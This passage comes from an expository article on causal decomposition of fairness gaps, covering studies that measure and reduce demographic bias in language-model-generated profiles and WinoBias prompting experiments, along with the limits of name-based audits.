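The split also depends on the role the analyst gives each variable. In the earlier example of leadership words, the 24 points that run through genre count as spurious if the analyst treats genre as a confounder and as indirect if the analyst treats it as a mediator.

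### What an unrecorded variable does to the split

An analyst can calculate every average in the list from ordinary records:

E[Y(x, W(x′)) | x″] = Σ E[Y | x, z, w] P(w | x′, z) P(z | x″)

where the sum runs over all values of z and w. For the 50% figure, x is "woman" and the other two values are "man". The formula requires overlap, and Z has to contain every common cause of sex and education, of sex and salary, and of education and salary. A common cause of sex and age can stay unrecorded, because the formula uses each group's actual ages.

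Leaving out a variable doesn't change the 20-point gap, but it changes the split:

| Missing from the data | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Age | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| Education | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| Family wealth | 8.3 | 7.7 | 4 |

An analyst who omits age or education counts its contribution as direct, so employers appear to discriminate more than they do. The last row assumes that half of each sex comes from wealthy families, and that wealth raises the chance of a degree by 40 percentage points and lowers the risk of a low salary by 20. Education is then a collider of sex and wealth. Among graduates, 75% of the women and 67% of the men come from wealthy families, and this difference hides part of the direct effect.

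*Detecting clinician implicit biases in diagnoses using proximal causal inference* (Liu, Altman and Syrgkanis, 2025) deals mainly with a missing mediator. A patient's sex or race can affect a diagnosis through the patient's health or through the doctor's prejudice, and nobody records a person's true state of health. In a partly simulated test with a direct effect of 0.5, ordinary regression on imperfect measures of health gave estimates of 1.10 and 1.39. A method that uses two sets of proxies, as the proximal method for hidden confounders does, gave 0.54 and 0.53. With real diagnoses from the UK Biobank, only 34 of 102 combinations of patient group and disease passed the tests of the method's assumptions.

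More detailed splits require more assumptions. *Fair Enough?* (2023) notes that effects for individuals are less likely to be identified than group averages. Where the assumptions are too strong, *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) suggests calculating bounds.

### Gaps in the world and gaps that a model adds

A conventional classifier predicts only the outcome and takes everything else from real records. A language model can also invent a person's education, age and race, so its profiles can differ from reality at each step. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, separates these steps by replacing survey data with the model's choices in three stages:

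1. The model chooses only the outcome.
2. The model also chooses the mediators.
3. The model chooses everything, including the protected attribute and the background covariates.

The formula for the averages stays the same, except each of its three factors can come from the survey or the model. The difference between the model's gap and the real one is the sum of the changes in the direct, indirect and spurious effects. Each change is the sum of its three stages.

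Plečko tested ten open-weight models on three American surveys from 2023, using 8,192 people from each. The models were given the known facts about a person and asked to write a short story that also mentioned the missing ones. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, then extracted the answers. In a check of 140 extracted facts, 4.9% were unclear from the story, and the extraction matched a human reader's answers on 96.4% of the rest.

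The surveys themselves contain these effects, in percentage points with 95% intervals:

| Outcome | Groups compared | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly marijuana use | Black or Hispanic and White | −3.8 ± 1.8 | 0.2 ± 0.7 | 1.8 ± 1.0 |
| Diabetes | Black or Hispanic and White | 5.7 ± 2.0 | 2.7 ± 1.3 | −5.2 ± 1.3 |
| Salary below $50,000 | Women and men | 10.4 ± 1.9 | 0.3 ± 1.3 | 0.5 ± 2.7 |

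The diabetes figures add up to a gap of only 3.2 points because the Black and Hispanic respondents were younger, which offsets most of their higher risk.

For every model, Plečko compared nine effects per survey with the real ones. An effect counts as amplified if it has the same sign but is larger, dampened if it is smaller, and reversed if it has the opposite sign:

| Model | Amplified | Dampened | Reversed |
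|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 15% | 56% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 30% | 59% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41% | 33% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 30% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 44% | 15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 37% | 56% | 7% |
| Phi-4 | 22% | 56% | 22% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 44% | 48% | 7% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 15% | 41% | 44% |

These shares are a rough guide at best. Plečko describes them as shares of the effects that disadvantage women or minorities, but the percentages match counts out of all 27 effects, including two kinds that favour minorities. In a third of the comparisons, the real-world effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so chance alone can reverse its sign. Models from the same developer were no more alike than chance would predict.

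The paper gives the size of the effects for two combinations of model and survey, and for sex and salary it gives only the survey's own effects and the pooled shares. Some of the detailed figures are:

| Effect | Survey | Model chooses outcome | …and mediators | …and everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, marijuana, direct | −3.8 ± 1.8 | −1.8 ± 2.7 | +4.3 ± 2.9 | −1.0 ± 8.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, diabetes, indirect | 2.7 ± 1.3 | 3.2 ± 1.3 | −0.1 ± 1.8 | −6.3 ± 1.5 |
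| Qwen 3.5 27B, diabetes, spurious | −5.2 ± 1.3 | −1.8 ± 1.3 | −4.8 ± 2.4 | −1.6 ± 3.3 |

In Gemma's stories, minorities use more marijuana than White people of the same age, sex, education and income, the reverse of the survey result. This reversal appears only when Gemma also generates the education and income, so it might not appear if Gemma were given complete records. When Gemma generates everything, the estimate is too uncertain to interpret. Qwen's direct effect on diabetes also reversed, from 5.7 to −1.8 points, mostly in the first stage. The two cases come from 30 combinations, so the intervals overstate the certainty of the more marginal results, but Qwen's indirect effect is too large for that to matter.

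The survey side of the comparison needs the same common causes as the applicant example. The marijuana graph includes age and sex as background covariates but not place of residence, although marijuana laws differ between states. If minorities and White people tend to live under different laws, the estimated direct effect of race includes the effects of those laws. The salary survey covers only employed adults. This may add selection bias, because both sex and unrecorded variables that influence pay affect who has a job.

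On the model's side, the first stage needs no such records, because the tester writes every fact in the prompt. From the second stage on, the model generates several facts in one story, along with details such as a job or a city. An unrecorded detail that influences both the income and the outcome can distort the split, just as family wealth can. The model might also generate a salary first and then a sex to match, which would reverse the arrows in the graph. Plečko leaves this possibility to future work.

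### Removing chosen effects from generated profiles

Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026) go on to remove effects in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*. In their example, an analyst needs fictional applicants to test an employment service, so the analyst supplies sex and age and asks for stories that mention education, employment and salary. In the stories, sex should have no direct effect on employment or salary, but differences that arise through education may remain.

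The CFG system identifies the variables in the request, estimates their joint distribution from a survey and obtains a causal graph, which the user can correct. After the user chooses which effects to remove, CFG adapts the survey data one variable at a time in causal order. To remove an effect of gender on a variable, for example, it gives a woman at the 70th percentile among comparable women the value at the 70th percentile among comparable men. CFG then draws a complete record from the adapted distribution, and the language model only turns that record into a story.

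In the invented pool of applicants, the choices would have these results:

| Effects removed | Women with low salaries | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20 points |
| Direct | 50% | 10 points |
| Direct and indirect | 44% | 4 points |
| Direct, indirect and spurious | 40% | 0 |

Permitted paths are the "business necessity" exceptions. If the user permits education, CFG keeps every path from sex to salary that passes through education, including the one that continues through employment. It still removes the path that passes through employment alone. A permitted set is guaranteed to be identified if, for each variable in it, the set also includes every cause of that variable that the protected attribute affects. To have this guarantee, a user who permits employment would also have to permit education. Other choices need stronger assumptions.

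Okanović and colleagues prove a guarantee for removing all directed effects:

P_adapted(y | x, z) = P(y | x₀, z)

Women and men of the same age then have the same distribution of education, employment and salary. A gap between all women and all men can remain if their ages differ. The guarantee also covers requests in the opposite direction, such as guessing an applicant's sex from age and salary, because salary in the adapted distribution gives no information about sex once age is known.

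The experiments used four language models, the same three surveys and a synthetic population with known effects. These are the average sizes of the effects, in percentage points, before and after removal:

| Effects removed | Quantity measured | Intermediate outcomes, such as income | Final outcomes, such as diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Direct effect | 5.59 → 0.75 | 6.82 → 1.32 |
| Indirect | Indirect effect | 3.33 → 1.04 | 2.62 → 0.97 |
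| Spurious | Spurious effect | 0.76 → 0.09 | 2.98 → 0.08 |
| All three | Whole gap | 8.65 → 0.64 | 6.56 → 0.54 |

When the user permitted education and removed everything else, the salary gap in the synthetic population fell from 9.27 to 4.15 points. With nothing removed, CFG reproduced the surveys' gaps better than ordinary prompts did. Its average error for final outcomes was 0.49 to 0.66 points, compared with 4.1 to 10.3 for a plain request.

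These results follow largely from the design, since the language model no longer chooses the facts. They confirm that CFG fits the data well and that the facts in the stories match the drawn records at least 98.7% of the time. They don't show that the models are less biased. In a sample story with all effects on salary removed, the model made the part-time worker a library assistant called Martha who loves gardening. One story can't establish a stereotype, but CFG doesn't control details like these.

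The guarantee depends on how accurate the graph is. If nobody recorded age in the invented pool, CFG would treat the age-related 4 points as direct and remove them, even if the user wanted to keep them. If nobody recorded family wealth, a user who permitted education would keep 7.7 points instead of 6, because CFG would wrongly attribute 1.7 points of pay discrimination to education.

A language model can propose the graph, but its answer needs checking. GPT-6 Astra matched the reference graph in 51 of 60 attempts. For a system that removes online posts, the language model sometimes treated a post's content as background, whereas in the reference graph the author's language affects the content. Both graphs are defensible, and the choice between them determines whether the contribution of content counts as spurious or indirect.

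### Regulating the routes with prompts

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Fairness*, draw the routes inside the language model, where gender can reach a decision through gendered wording or through its association with occupations:

```
Gender  →  Gendered wording  →  Decision
Gender  →  Selection of text  ←  Occupation  →  Facts without gender  →  Decision
```

They attribute the second route to selection, because the training text overrepresents some combinations, such as male chief executives. They treat a prompt as a further selection that can offset this one, and propose three strategies:

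- encourage the model to rely on facts that don't mention gender
- tell it to assume that women and men are equally common in each occupation
- tell it not to use gender

They present a proof that the decision is independent of gender if the strategies fully achieve their aims. But the proof shows only that the gendered wording and the facts are each independent of gender, which isn't enough because the two combined could still reveal it. If two fair coins always match for women and always differ for men, neither coin alone reveals a person's gender, but the pair does. Users also can't check whether a prompt has achieved its aims inside the model, so support for the method has to come from experiments.

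The main test was WinoBias, a set of sentences with two occupations and a pronoun. In one example, a driver gives a teacher a ride, "but she had an accident on the way". The method first asks which is more likely, that the driver had the accident or that the teacher did. It then gives the model its own answer, adds that both occupations are equally likely to be male or female, and asks whom "she" refers to. Accuracy on the sentences that require knowledge of the world changed as follows:

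| Model | Counter-stereotypical sentences | Stereotypical sentences | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 43.0% → 73.3% | 79.2% → 74.0% | 36.2 → 0.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.0% → 72.7% | 94.0% → 84.7% | 31.1 → 11.9 |
| Claude 2 | 67.6% → 74.1% | 92.1% → 75.2% | 24.6 → 1.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.5% → 94.6% | 98.0% → 96.7% | 15.5 → 2.2 |

All four models are now old. Claude 2's gap narrowed mostly because the model made more mistakes on stereotypical sentences, and its average accuracy fell from 79.9% to 74.6%.

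Most of the improvement comes from giving GPT-4 its own answer to the neutral question. By default, GPT-4 answered the neutral question correctly but the original one wrongly for 26.9% of the counter-stereotypical sentences. This share fell only to 25.8% when GPT-4 was told that the occupations were balanced, but to 5.3% when it was given its own neutral answer, and to 1.8% with both. A simple explanation is that the model has already answered the question before it sees the pronoun.

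In a second test, GPT-4 answered questions about people from different social groups using text that contained the correct answer. The method raised accuracy from 68.4% to 97.6% for questions about socioeconomic status and from 72.3% to 88.7% for physical appearance. A third test used 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's stated age, gender and race. Showing the model its own answer to a version without these details reduced the differences between groups, but no prompt eliminated them.

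When a tester writes the whole prompt, no unrecorded confounder can create the total effect of changing a pronoun or a stated race. But dividing that effect between the two routes would require measuring the model's internal representations, and an unrecorded feature that influences both routes could make one look responsible for an effect that comes through the other. Li and colleagues measure only the final answers, so their results show which prompts work but not which route a prompt has blocked.

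### Can anyone intervene on race or sex?

Some statisticians object to treating race or sex as a cause, on the principle that there is "no causation without manipulation". Nobody can assign a person a different race or sex, so do(race) doesn't describe a possible experiment. What would stay the same is also unclear, because if a woman had been born a man, her schooling, interests and friends might have been different, and "the same person" might not exist. On this view, the education that a female applicant "would have had" as a man is not a fact that better data could reveal.

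The usual approach is to change what the decision-maker perceives. An employer sees only an application, so a tester can alter the name or the stated sex while leaving the qualifications alone. This intervention is well defined, and it estimates something close to the direct effect at the moment of decision. It works particularly well for language models because they receive only the text.

This reply doesn't work for the indirect effect, because changing the name on an application can't change the applicant's education. But an analyst can interpret the 6 points in the applicant example without imagining a change of sex, as the part of the gap that would close if women had the same education as men of the same age. Changing education is possible in principle, although the calculation still requires data on every common cause of education and salary.

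The objection also applies to Plečko's comparison of models with surveys. When a model chooses only the outcome, the direct effect is the effect of the race stated in the prompt, whereas in the survey it is a difference between people who have lived different lives. Subtracting one from the other can show that a model's profiles don't match the population, but the two numbers don't measure the same intervention.

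### What a name signals

In name-based audits, researchers send employers equivalent applications under names that suggest different groups, assign the names at random and compare the responses. Random assignment removes every back-door path into the name. In real applications, the parents' social class can influence both the name and the applicant's schooling, so an analyst would have to record the parents' class.

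Randomizing the name doesn't separate the different things that it signals:

```
Name  →  Perceived race  →  Response
Name  →  Perceived class  →  Response
Perceived race  →  Perceived class
```

Suppose 60% of the Black-sounding names in an audit also sound working-class, compared with 20% of the White-sounding ones. If sounding Black lowers the chance of an interview by 2 points and sounding working-class lowers it by 10, the gap in the audit is 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 6 points. The names caused the gap, but two thirds of it came through perceived class.

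Whether those 4 points are racial discrimination depends on the last arrow. If employers assume that an applicant is working-class because the name sounds Black, perceived class mediates the effect of perceived race, and holding it fixed would hide part of the discrimination. If the chosen names are common among poorer families of either race, the 4 points come from a flaw in the name list. Researchers can correct the list by balancing the names on the education of the parents who choose them. This keeps the effect of employers' assumptions in the measurement, whereas balancing the names on the class that readers perceive would remove it.

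Stating a person's race outright avoids the choice of names, but a model can still infer class from the statement, and few real applications contain one. Tonneau and colleagues found that names, dialect and explicit statements can produce racial gaps in opposite directions, which fits this account because each signal conveys something besides race. An audit that uses one kind of signal therefore measures the effect of that signal, and auditors need to test several kinds to find out how much of the effect the signals share.
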